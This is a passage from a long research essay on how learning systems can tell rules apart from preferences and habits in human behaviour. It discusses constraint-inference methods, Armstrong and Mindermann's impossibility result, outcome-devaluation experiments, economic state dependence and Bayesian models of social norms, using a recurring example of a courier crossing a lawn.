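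The design also helps rule out habit. Most people have years of practice at stopping for red lights, and that habit might have carried over to the screen. Gächter and colleagues therefore ran a version in which participants had to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared. Nobody has practised that, and 59.7 percent still waited.

In further experiments, the researchers changed what happened to people who broke the rule.

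| Consequence of breaking the rule | Share who obeyed |
|---|---|
| The participant earns more | 55 percent |
| The participant earns more, but a charity loses a one-dollar donation | 61 percent |
| The charity loses the donation, and the participant has a 10 percent chance of losing all earnings from the task | 62 percent |
| The charity loses the donation, and the participant has a 90 percent chance of losing all earnings from the task | 78 percent |

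If people cared only about their own expected earnings, nobody would have obeyed in the first three rows and everybody would have obeyed in the last. The participants responded to incentives, but far less than this would predict.

A fixed dislike of moving on red could explain any single row of the results, because a noisily rational person who obeys about half the time behaves as if moving early carried a penalty about as large as the money it saves. But it doesn't explain why people's answers changed when Gächter and colleagues asked what they would do if different shares of the other participants obeyed. When at most a fifth of the others obeyed, 28.5 percent said they would obey, compared with 56 percent when more than four fifths did. In another experiment, participants who saw six others break the rule obeyed 55 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for those who saw nobody.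 Many people's compliance evidently depended on what others did, which is common for a rule but unusual for a taste.

About 23 percent of participants said they would obey the rule no matter how few of the others did. They come closest to following an absolute rule, but the experiments don't show that they would refuse to break it at any price. Only a dollar was at stake, and the researchers never raised the gain from breaking the rule step by step. Repeating the task with stakes of ten, a hundred and a thousand dollars would be useful.

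### Food taboos and food prices

Food prices provide something closer to the price test outside the laboratory. In *How Do We Choose Our Identity?*, Atkin, Colson-Sihra and Shayo (2019) analysed about 350,000 surveys of Indian households from 1987 to 2000. They studied beef, pork, alcohol and meat in general, each of which is taboo for some religious groups but not others. Beef is taboo for Hindus, for example, and pork and alcohol are taboo for Muslims. They could therefore compare how households in the same district responded to a food's price, depending on whether the food was taboo for them.

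They estimated how the probability that a household buys none of a food changes with the logarithm of its price. In their basic comparison, the coefficient was 0.0427 for non-taboo foods and 0.0045 for taboo foods. Doubling the price would therefore raise the share of households that abstain by about 3 percentage points for a non-taboo food, but by only about 0.3 points for a taboo one. With stricter controls, the effect for taboo foods was close to zero in one comparison and about a fifth of the effect for other foods in another.

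The low response to price is what one would expect if people followed a rule that ignores price, but also if they strongly disliked pork. Almost no Muslim households reported buying pork, and someone far from buying a food barely responds to a small change in its price. In the noisily rational model with β at 1, a gain of 0.1 units raises the probability of an action by 2.5 percentage points if it starts at 50 percent, but by only 0.1 points if it starts at 1 percent. The low response therefore shows only that these households are far from buying pork.

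Other results in the study are harder to explain by taste alone. When other taboo foods became 10 percent more expensive, abstention from a taboo food rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points more than the same price rise would have produced for foods that were not taboo. So when pork became more expensive, Muslims tended to drink less alcohol. Atkin and colleagues explain this by supposing that people choose how strongly to identify with their religion. A higher pork price makes religious observance relatively more attractive, since an observant Muslim wouldn't have bought pork anyway, and someone who becomes more observant also gives up alcohol. Disliking the taste of pork would not have this effect. Nor would embarrassment about admitting to eating pork, because nobody has an obvious reason to hide it more when alcohol becomes more expensive.

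Abstention from taboo foods also rose around outbreaks of Hindu-Muslim violence, after controlling for prices and incomes. The researchers could not completely rule out that changes in identity had contributed to the violence, but the pattern again suggests that group membership matters as well as taste.

However, an analysis of 124 foods found that households moved away from the typical diet of their religion, and towards that of their state or language group, when the religious diet became relatively more expensive. The analysis covers whole diets and not just strict taboos, but it suggests that a rule can hold despite the price of one forbidden item but weaken when the whole way of life around it becomes expensive. A learner that varied only the gain from crossing the lawn would miss this effect. The courier might refuse every bonus, yet stop caring about the owner's rules once following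 all of them made her job too hard.

### Limits that hold on average

Methods that treat a ban as absolute can't represent a rule that sometimes gives way, because a single violation in the demonstrations rules out the ban. Several algorithms therefore tolerate violations, but the numbers they learn mean different things.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for learning soft constraints, such as a rule to use no more than 3 units of energy per trip on average. The method assumes the reward is known and learns the constraints iteratively.

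1. An agent finds the behaviour that earns the most reward within the current limit, and the learner adds this behaviour to a list.
2. The learner changes the costs of actions so that the behaviours on the list become more expensive, while the expert's average cost stays within the limit.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method ends with an agent that behaves like the expert, provided that no other policy earns exactly the expert's total reward. The proof uses a cost proportional to the reward itself, which amounts to a rule against earning more than the expert did. Such a rule would also fit a courier who saves less time than she could because she hates wet shoes. So reproducing the expert's behaviour is no evidence that anyone had imposed a limit.

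The practical version of the method has no such guarantee. Still, on four simulated tasks where the researchers knew the true constraint, its mean squared error was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

They also applied it to about 100 recorded drives from a German highway, to learn how the required gap to the car in front depends on speed. The learned gap was 60 to 80 metres at 72 kilometres per hour and 125 to 150 metres at 144, or roughly 3 to 4 seconds in both cases. Nobody knows the true constraint here, or whether there was one. The drivers may have been following a rule about safe distances, but they may have felt nervous close to another car, or just kept their usual gap. The agent's task was to reach the end of the road without a collision, which leaves out any discomfort drivers feel when they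 are close to another car.

The cost that this method learns is the share of a set limit that an action uses up, not a price. It has meaning only relative to that limit, because doubling both the limit and every cost leaves the rule unchanged. The limit also affects the result. In two grid tests, the method marked more places as costly when the researchers raised the limit.

Drivers in a hurry could help separate an average limit from a dislike, as the courier's urgent parcels did, but the recordings don't show which drivers were in a hurry.

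### Penalties that serve as prices

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, start from the question of whether a driver should break the speed limit in an emergency. Their method learns hard and soft constraints together by finding a penalty to subtract from the known reward:

learned reward = known reward − penalty

This number is a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. In the grid experiments, a straight step carries a penalty of 4 and a violation carries a penalty of 50, so an agent that plans well would walk up to 12 extra steps to avoid one violation, but not 13. The same formula describes a courier who hates wet grass enough to give it a penalty of 50, and the method cannot distinguish her from one who obeys a rule. The model can represent an emergency only as a large gain, so a robot that has learned to speed for a dying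 passenger would also speed for a large enough bonus.

To compare their results with methods that learn absolute bans, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the action is forbidden:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ) / σ))

Here σ measures how much rewards vary across the known and learned versions of the task. A penalty of σ gives a probability of 50 percent, and a penalty of 3σ gives 88 percent. The method worked best when actions with a probability of 60 percent or more were counted as banned, a cut-off that corresponds to a penalty of about 1.4σ. With this cut-off, it did better than Scobee and Sastry's search when there were few demonstrations and about as well when there were many.

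The conversion is reasonable for that comparison, but the word "probability" is misleading outside it. The formula depends only on the size of the penalty relative to other rewards, so an action that is disliked strongly enough will always count as probably forbidden, while breaking a mild rule, such as one against stepping on the edge of the lawn, will count as probably permitted.

Papadimitriou and Brown get more information by asking a person to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Their method labels each feature of the task as a constraint or not, and assigns a penalty for violating it. It then searches for labels and penalties under which demonstrations in better groups earn more reward.

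Rankings give the order of the groups but little information about the distances between them, so the researchers also ask the person how the gaps compare. In one simulated test, the penalty was 10 units for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. The person said that the gap between bad and very bad demonstrations was about four times the gap between good and bad ones, and the algorithm adjusted its settings until the gaps between the groups' average rewards roughly matched that ratio. This brought the estimated penalties considerably closer to the true ones.

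The algorithm takes the relative severity of a violation largely from what the person says and converts it into units of reward. This helps when behaviour is uninformative, because a careful demonstrator may never enter either region. But someone could put a walk over wet grass in the "very bad" group because she was worried about her shoes, and the method would label grass as a constraint with a large penalty. Asking people separately which demonstrations broke a rule would address this directly.

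### Rules with exceptions

In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray (2025) learn rules that people can read, such as "stay on the road" and "enter a junction only on a green light". A learning agent first finds actions that it rates as best but the experts never took. A second program generalises from these actions to a logical rule, and the agent is then penalised for breaking it. Because the method infers rules from what the experts never did, it could also produce "stay on the road" if they all merely disliked driving on grass.

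In a traffic simulation, the researchers blocked the road with a pothole and added demonstrations of cars leaving the road to get past it. An absolute ban on leaving the road would have left the agent stuck. Symplex instead learned a new rule against driving into the pothole, with a larger penalty than the rule against leaving the road. The agent therefore left the road briefly, incurring the smaller penalty, and reached its goal.

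Symplex gives newer rules larger penalties so that they can override older ones. The size of a penalty therefore doesn't measure how serious a rule is or how much anyone dislikes breaking it. Symplex's method works for the pothole, but the order of the penalties would have been reversed if the system had learned about potholes before roads.

Deane and Ray also suggest that a person could guide the system, as it learns, towards a version of the first rule that contains the exception. Both solutions produce the same drive past the pothole. However, a car with the written exception would leave the road only at a pothole, while a car that is penalised for leaving the road would also do so for any shortcut whose benefit exceeds the penalty.

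## How can a habit be recognised?

A habit can be recognised when a person keeps doing something after the reasons for it have disappeared. To recognise one, a learner has to know what the reasons were, or see what the person does just after they change. Recordings of ordinary days rarely show either. Psychologists therefore create such changes in the laboratory, and economists look for changes that occurred outside it, such as a year in which an employer made all its staff choose their health insurance again.

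### Separating wants from planning

What a person does depends on what she wants and on how she turns those wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the rule for doing this a planner. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it can represent good planning, bad planning or routine. The learner sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

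For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three extreme explanations that fit every possible record of behaviour. They would explain the courier's behaviour as follows.

| How she turns wants into actions | What she wants | What a robot serving her wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the same steps whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything at all |
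| She takes the step that pleases her most at that moment | Exactly the steps she takes | Keep to the path |
| She takes the step that pleases her least at that moment | To avoid exactly the steps she takes | Keep off the path |

The courier acts purely from habit in the top row and purely from preference in the middle row. Watching her in other places doesn't help tell the two apart, because both explanations can fit whatever she does there. The robot can't hedge either, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

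When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that choosing the simplest one makes the problem worse.

1. Any explanation that fits yields the policy once a computer runs the planner on the reward function. That takes one short instruction, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
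2. A programmer who has the policy can write each extreme explanation with a few short instructions, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy".
3. The extreme explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A realistic explanation also has to state how strong each of the person's biases is and when it applies, which takes more information than the policy contains.

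A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the extremes. We can't even use it to distinguish what the courier wants from the opposite, because reversing her reward function and having the planner reverse it again adds almost nothing to the program.

Step 4 is a conjecture, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it persuasively. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what counts as rational. The other steps hold for any programming language in which the instructions are short.

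"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable planning, and that it can't learn these from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. That leaves open how much a machine has to assume.

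### Modest assumptions about how people plan

One way is to list common mistakes and let the learner choose among them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, and for hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may set out for a better reward and give in to a worse one on the way, or may foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid it.

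In one test, an agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A learner that ignored impatience inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model put the probability that it preferred the café at 59 percent, because the agent had taken a detour to the café that avoided the doughnut shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent also judged that the agent preferred the café. This is a small majority, and an inference that comes naturally to people can still be wrong.

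The model's list of mistakes doesn't include habit. In another episode, the agent heads towards the café but ends up in a doughnut shop, even though another branch was closer to its starting point. Participants suggested that the agent had given in to temptation, didn't know about the closer branch or preferred the farther one. Someone who always eats at the farther branch might take the same walk, and the model would have to attribute the walk to one of the causes it includes.

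Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid a list of biases by learning the planner from data with a neural network. They still had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly perfectly, and they tried both options.

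The tests used simulated demonstrators in small grids. Six either planned perfectly or had a bias such as shortsightedness or overconfidence, and six more were noisy versions of these. The score is the share of the possible reward that an agent would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function.

| What the learner assumed about planning | Average score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator plans perfectly | 67 percent |
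| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 80 percent |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90 percent |
| Learned, starting from nearly perfect planning | About 86 percent |

Without known rewards or the starting point of nearly perfect planning, the score was close to zero, in line with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The score therefore depended heavily on these assumptions.

The neural network planners also scored lower when the demonstrator planned perfectly, at about 87 percent, compared with 98 percent for a learner that used an exact planner. The exact planner even worked for most of the biases, but its score fell to 9 percent for a demonstrator whose only flaw was random error. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners need a middle ground between relying on fixed assumptions and learning purely from data.

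None of Shah and colleagues' demonstrators had a habit. A habit would break the assumption that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. The professor who walks to the closed entrance of his own building would look for an open door at a building he had never visited, because his planning depends on what he has done in that place before. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

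*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* also relaxes the usual assumptions, by considering a demonstrator who is still learning the task. It proves that some methods can recover what such a person wants and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. But in both of its models the learner approaches good performance over time, whereas a person with a settled routine may have stopped improving.

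### Making the usual outcome worthless

Psychologists have a more direct test, called outcome devaluation. They train an animal or a person to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the behaviour continues. They give no rewards during this final stage. Otherwise, the animal or person could learn from receiving the worthless reward, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the behaviour reflected what they already knew before the test.

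Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of whether they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the others an aversion to the free food. The rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Since both groups had acquired aversions of similar strength, a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The rats seem to have pressed to get the food, so the behaviour was not a habit.

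In later experiments by Dickinson and others, however, rats that had been trained for a long time kept pressing for food they no longer wanted (described in de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). Psychologists take this persistence as the mark of a habit.

For the courier, the equivalent test would be to give her waterproof boots. If she took the path only because she dislikes wet shoes, and crossing the grass saves useful time, she would now cross. A courier with a habit would stay on the path, but so would one obeying a ban, so the test separates a habit from a preference but not from a prohibition. The owner's permission to cross can separate habit from prohibition, because it frees a courier who was obeying a ban to cross, while one acting from habit would keep to the path, at least at first.

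If she still takes the path after getting the boots and the permission, habit is the most likely of the three explanations. But she might also enjoy the view from the path, and the boots would not remove that reason for taking it.

### Why the test is harder with people

Long practice turns rats' actions into habits, but de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same effect in people and failed. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals in response to signals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Presses on that side fell by 74 percent, compared with 2 percent on the side still connected, and longer practice made no significant difference.

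Another of the experiments closely followed the only published study that had succeeded with people. The 51 participants pressed buttons for chocolate sweets or popcorn, ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it, and then pressed again. One group had pressed about 2,100 times on average and the other about 11,400 times, over three days. Both groups cut back equally on pressing for the snack they were tired of, although the group with more practice was more likely to agree that they had pressed without having to remember to.

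The popcorn-eating cinema-goers and the professor at the closed door suggest that people do form habits, and De Wit and colleagues don't conclude otherwise. Even more training might have produced habits in their experiments, as might a task that left people less attention to spare. A few days in a laboratory are also a poor match for years on the same delivery route. A later study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the task to a game on participants' phones and found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. The more engaged players were more likely to stay flexible, even though they got more practice.

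The test can also misclassify goal-directed actions as habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that this happens when the devaluation is too weak. For example, if the courier's waterproof boots leaked, the courier would have good reason to stay on the path. De Wit and colleagues checked for this by asking participants in the shock experiment how sure they were that the disconnected side was safe. The average answer was about 85 out of 100, so some of them may have pressed the pedal in case it wasn't.

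Even a clear result is ambiguous, because someone who persists may have a strong habit or may be bad at overriding a weak one. De Wit and colleagues suggest that earlier findings about people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may reflect poor control rather than unusually strong habits. Psychologists' other standard test reverses the link between action and reward, so that acting prevents the reward. This test can miss habits, according to *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025).

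### Past choices or lasting tastes?

Economists, who usually can't run such experiments, face a related puzzle. People who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year. Being unemployed may itself have lowered their chances of working, or they may differ from other people in some lasting way that kept them out of work in both years. James Heckman, who set out the problem in 1981, called the first case true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence. A habit is a kind of true state dependence, while a lasting taste produces only the spurious kind.

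Economists also have trouble telling habit from other causes of repeated choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economics and machine learning arrived at closely related models with the same formula for noisy choice. Economists interpret the noise as the effect of factors the person knows about but the analyst can't observe. If one of those factors lasts, such as a bad knee, the person will repeat the same choices even without a habit.

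The order of choices can help reveal a habit. If a courier has a fixed taste and nothing around her changes, the sequence path, path, lawn, lawn is exactly as likely as path, lawn, path, lawn. If she tends to repeat her last choice, long runs are more likely. But a week of rain would also produce a run, and some habits can't be detected from the order at all.

Heckman explained the distinction with urns of coloured balls, and an urn shows how completely a habit can hide. Suppose a courier's urn starts with one white ball for the path and one black ball for the lawn. Before each trip she draws a ball, follows it, and puts it back with another of the same colour, so every choice strengthens itself. The probability that she takes the path n times in a row is

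1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

Couriers might instead have no habits but differ in their tastes, each with a fixed probability of taking the path. If these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a courier picked at random also has a 1/(n + 1) chance of taking the path n times in a row. Every possible sequence of trips is equally likely under the two accounts, so no number of ordinary recordings, from any number of couriers, could distinguish habit from differing tastes.

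To tell a habit from a fixed taste, something outside her control has to change what she has done without changing what she likes. Suppose she has taken the path ten times. Fixed taste and habit both give a probability of 11/12 that she will take it again. Roadworks then close the path, and she has to cross the lawn on her next ten trips. If she has a fixed taste, the probability is still 11/12 when the path reopens. If her choices follow the urn, it now holds 11 balls of each colour, and the probability has dropped to 1/2. In practice, a detour can also teach people something, such as that the grass is drier than it looks, and an observer would have to rule this out before attributing the change to habit.

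### When everyone has to choose again

Benjamin Handel (2013) studied a natural experiment at a large American firm that changed its range of health plans and made every employee pick one, with no default. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, even though prices had changed a lot.

The forced choice shows what employees preferred when they had to think about it. If preferences were all that mattered, they would also predict how employees responded to the later prices. New employees provide a second comparison because they had to choose a plan in the later years, at the same prices as their colleagues. Where existing employees keep plans that similar new employees reject, the difference measures inertia. For some employees, their plan became worse than an alternative no matter what care they later needed, yet many of them kept it, which a taste for the plan's benefits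 can hardly explain.

The same comparison would work for couriers. Suppose the firm starts paying for speed, which makes crossing worth 2 units more than taking the path. New couriers, who plan their routes from scratch, cross on 88 percent of trips, while couriers who started before the change cross on 30 percent. With β at 1, the log odds of crossing are 2 for the new couriers and −0.85 for the existing ones, so inertia has the same effect on the existing couriers as a dislike of crossing worth 2.85 units. Handel estimated the value of inertia in a similar way, in dollars.

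Inertia is broader than habit, because it also includes the bother of filling in forms and not having noticed that prices changed. The comparison can also mislead where rules are involved. If the new couriers cross the lawn only because nobody has told them about the sign on it, the veterans' obedience will look like inertia.

### Options that never come to mind

A habit can work by keeping a person from considering alternatives. Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl (2021) showed how to detect unconsidered options from people's choices alone, by looking at how those choices respond to price.

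They start from the premise that someone who weighs every option cares only about the differences between them. If a courier has only two routes, the path and the lawn, making the path a minute slower should therefore affect her choice as much as making the lawn route a minute faster. A courier who takes the path out of habit will notice when it gets slower, and may start to think about alternatives, but she won't notice when the lawn route gets faster because she never considers it.

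The table compares two couriers who each cross the lawn on 5 percent of trips. One always weighs both routes. The other considers the lawn on only one trip in ten, and crosses it on half of those trips. If her path gets worse by one unit, she considers the lawn on three trips in ten.

| | Crossings now | If the lawn gets better by one unit | If the path gets worse by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| She weighs both routes on every trip | 5 percent | 12.5 percent | 12.5 percent |
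| She seldom considers the lawn | 5 percent | 7.3 percent | 21.9 percent |

The learner can infer the change in attention from the gap between the two responses. Here 21.9 is three times 7.3 because the courier considers the lawn three times as often. To find out how often she considered it originally, the learner needs a further assumption, such as that everyone looks for alternatives once the usual option is bad enough. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their method in a laboratory experiment and recovered both what participants wanted and which options they had considered.

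Asymmetry has other possible causes. Many people mind losing a minute more than they enjoy gaining one, which would also make the courier respond more to a slower path. The method also can't tell a habit from a ban if she never crosses under any conditions, because both responses are then zero.

### Building habits into a model

Some recent models represent habit separately from goal-directed action. In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) treat habit as an agent's distribution over possible intentions before it takes any goal into account, and goal-directed action as the distribution afterwards. Training penalises the distance between the two, which lets a simulated robot use skills learned as habits to reach new goals. But the robot forms its habits by learning what earns reward, so a habit in this sense is a quick way of getting reward, not a routine that continues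 after it has stopped being useful.

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, separate habit from reward altogether. Each action in their model has a value between 0 and 1 for the current goal and a habit strength between 0 and 1 that takes no account of results. The simulated person takes the action with the highest total drive:

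drive = w × value + (1 − w) × habit strength

The weight w falls when the person is stressed, depleted or mentally overloaded. Suppose the path has a value of 0.6 and a habit strength of 0.8, while the lawn has a value of 1 and no habit strength. When the courier is calm and w is 0.7, the lawn scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.66. If a bad morning lowers w to 0.56, the path scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.56. A courier who sticks to the path mainly on bad days would fit this pattern, though she might also just dislike wet shoes more when she is tired.

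To fill their model with habits, Bao and colleagues built a separate dataset of 571 pairs of a cue and a habitual action, such as seeing a glass of water and drinking it. They took the pairs from questionnaires, experiments and video collections specifically about habits, because observing daily behaviour doesn't reveal whether an action is habitual or goal-directed, and people's own explanations are unreliable. In a study of coffee drinking that they describe, habit and tiredness had effects of similar size, but participants attributed their drinking much more to tiredness, even when they were paid for accurate answers. Such errors are also a reason for caution about using human judges as a yardstick, as Evans and colleagues did.

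Of 53 participants who compared written sequences of behaviour, 35 found the full model, which includes habits, more human-like than a version with goals only. A language model chose 30 habits for each simulated person and guessed how strong each habit was from a description of that person's personality and life. This is reasonable for producing lifelike behaviour, but it provides no evidence that any real person has a particular habit. A learner using the model to explain a real person's behaviour would have to estimate the strength of each habit from that person's own history.

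### What a fixed file of demonstrations allows

A learner with a fixed set of recorded demonstrations can't hand out boots or close a path. It can use these tests only if such events happened during recording and the data show when they happened and to whom.

| Test | What the file must contain |
|---|---|
| Making the usual outcome worthless | A dated event that removed the reason for the action, and the person's first trips afterwards |
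| Changing the person's past | Each person's trips in order, with an interruption that forced a different choice and then ended |
| Comparing newcomers with veterans | Labels for who is new, a change in conditions, and trips by both groups after it |
| Comparing responses to each option | Separate changes in the cost of the usual option and of the alternative, and some trips that use the alternative |

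The courier's thirty recordings allow none of these, because she does the same thing every time and nothing around her changes. A larger set of recordings might allow several, but only if it still includes the names, dates and order of the trips. Rawat and Rust describe learners that imitate people from pairs of states and actions. Such a learner doesn't use that information, so whoever prepares the recordings may see no reason to keep it.

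Timing matters most for devaluation. Researchers withhold rewards during the laboratory test so that subjects can't learn from them, but a working courier learns what a route is like every time she uses it, so only her first few trips after the change resemble that test. If the file starts a month after she got her boots, she may already have broken the habit or found a new reason to stay on the path.

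## How do models of social norms separate rules from wishes?

Models of social norms compare several people, as some methods of constraint inference do, but they add onlookers' reactions as a new kind of evidence. If a courier crosses the lawn and a stranger tells her off, the scolding suggests a rule, because people seldom scold others for departing from a routine. But the stranger may just be fond of the grass, and if everybody obeys a rule, there may be no scolding to learn from.

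### An actor and an onlooker

The model that Tan and Ong propose has two people in it. An actor can keep or break a possible norm, and a judge, who happens to be watching, can reproach the actor for a breach. Five yes-or-no variables describe the situation:

- N: whether the norm exists
- D₁: whether the actor wants to do the action
- A₁: whether the actor does it
- D₂: whether the judge personally cares about the result
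- A₂: whether the judge reproaches the actor

Of the hidden variables, only the norm affects both people. A learner sees the two actions and infers the probability of the norm and of each wish.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. At the start, the learner thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a norm against crossing the lawn, a 50 percent chance that the courier wants to cross, and a 25 percent chance that the onlooker personally minds people treading on the grass. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume these wishes don't depend on the norm.

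| | If there is a norm | If there is no norm |
|---|---|---|
| A courier who wants to cross does so | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| A courier who doesn't want to cross does so | 0 | 0 |
| An onlooker who minds reproaches her for crossing | 60 percent | 20 percent |
| An onlooker who doesn't mind reproaches her for crossing | 20 percent | 0 |

Only half of couriers want to cross, so the chance of a crossing is 10 percent with a norm and 40 percent without one. If the courier crosses, the odds of a norm fall from 1:1 to 1:4, and the learner's belief in it drops from 50 to 20 percent.

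The onlooker then reproaches her. Averaged over onlookers who mind and those who don't, the chance of a reproach is 30 percent if there is a norm and 5 percent if there isn't. The reproach therefore raises the odds of a norm sixfold, to 6 to 4, and belief in the norm recovers to 60 percent. If the onlooker had said nothing, that belief would have fallen further, to about 16 percent.

The reproach also raises the probability that the onlooker personally minds from 25 to 70 percent, so it is evidence of both a rule and a wish. A reproach from a second onlooker would raise belief in the norm to 90 percent if the two onlookers have independent tastes. The increase would be smaller if their tastes were related, for example because they belong to the same gardening club.

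If the courier keeps to the path instead, belief in the norm rises from 50 to 60 percent, while the probability that she wants to cross falls from 50 to 33 percent. The model can therefore raise the probability of a rule and of a dislike at the same time, and more observations can change both.

Tan and Ong deliberately leave customs (statistical regularities in behaviour) out of their model, on the grounds that people can learn them directly by watching. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it is a problem for a learner that has to tell a custom from a rule. With the numbers above, ten couriers who all walk round the lawn would raise belief in a norm from 50 to 98 percent even if they were all following a custom, because a norm is the only thing in the model that ten people can have in common.

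### Trays and litter

Tan and Ong compared three models of how people think norms and wishes are connected. In the fully connected model, a norm affects what people want and also directly affects their actions. In the joint effect model, wishes are independent of the norm, and both influence actions, much as Kant distinguished duty from desire. In the desire mediation model, a norm influences actions only by changing what people want, in line with Hume's view that desires alone move people to act.

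Each of the 200 participants read two stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station but leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching, may ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy, who saw it, may ask Avery to pick it up.

For each story, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five groups. Four groups estimated the probabilities used in the models, such as how likely Bailey is to return a tray when there is a norm but Bailey doesn't want to. The fifth group judged how likely the norm and the wishes were, given what the characters did. Their belief in the norm fell after a breach and rose again after a reproach, as in the calculation about the lawn. The table shows how closely each model's output correlated with this group's average judgements.

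| Model | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Wishes only, no norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only, no wishes | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The fully connected model fitted best for littering but worst of the three for trays, where it did no better than a model with no norm. The tray result conflicts with the other groups' answers, which favoured the fully connected model in both stories. Participants expected norms to shape people's wishes, and also to change what people did even if their wishes stayed the same.

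Tan and Ong suggest that participants differed so much that averaging their judgements made the models harder to tell apart. Each correlation also uses only a few average judgements, so the gap between 0.944 and 0.981 is weak evidence that the models differ. The littering story separated the models better, perhaps because a prohibition tends to oppose what people want. In that story, the desire mediation model attributed the breach mainly to a wish to drop the paper, so its estimate of the norm stayed too high.

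Averaged over both stories, the fully connected model is slightly ahead, at 0.939 against 0.931 and 0.905. The results support the claim that people keep rules and wishes apart when they explain behaviour, but are weaker evidence of how people connect the two. Many participants were also certain of the norm before they saw anyone act, since trays and litter are familiar, so the experiment tested how people revise their beliefs about rules they already know. Tan and Ong recommend repeating it in a setting so unfamiliar that participants have no idea what the norms might be.

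### Reproaches as signals

Computer scientists study a similar problem called norm identification, in which a software agent joins a group and has to work out the rules without being told them. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes two earlier approaches. Savarimuthu and colleagues started from sanctions and searched for what had provoked them, which is difficult when agents mostly comply and sanctions are rare. Oren and Meneguzzi looked for states that agents always reach or always avoid. The simplest form of their approach assumes that nobody ever breaks a norm.

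Cranefield and colleagues combine the two. Their agents travel between places on a map, and the candidate norms are rules such as "never go to this place" or "after this place, go to that one next". For each candidate, the learner calculates the odds that it is a norm, relative to there being no norms.

Let s be the probability that somebody both notices a breach and sanctions it, and let u be the probability of a reproach for some reason unrelated to norms. Then

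P(reproach after a breach) = u + (1 − u) × s

P(reproach otherwise) = u

Cranefield and colleagues set u at 1 percent and s at about 98 percent. With these values, a reproach straight after a suspected breach multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 98, while a suspected breach that nobody reproaches divides them by 50. The next table shows how these figures change when people seldom reproach breaches, or often reproach others for other reasons.

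| Breaches that draw a sanction | Steps that draw a reproach for another reason | Odds of the norm after a reproach | Odds of the norm after a breach without a reproach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 percent | 1 percent | Multiplied by 98 | Divided by 50 |
| 30 percent | 1 percent | Multiplied by 31 | Divided by 1.4 |
| 30 percent | 10 percent | Multiplied by 3.7 | Divided by 1.4 |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | Multiplied by 1.45 | Divided by 1.05 |

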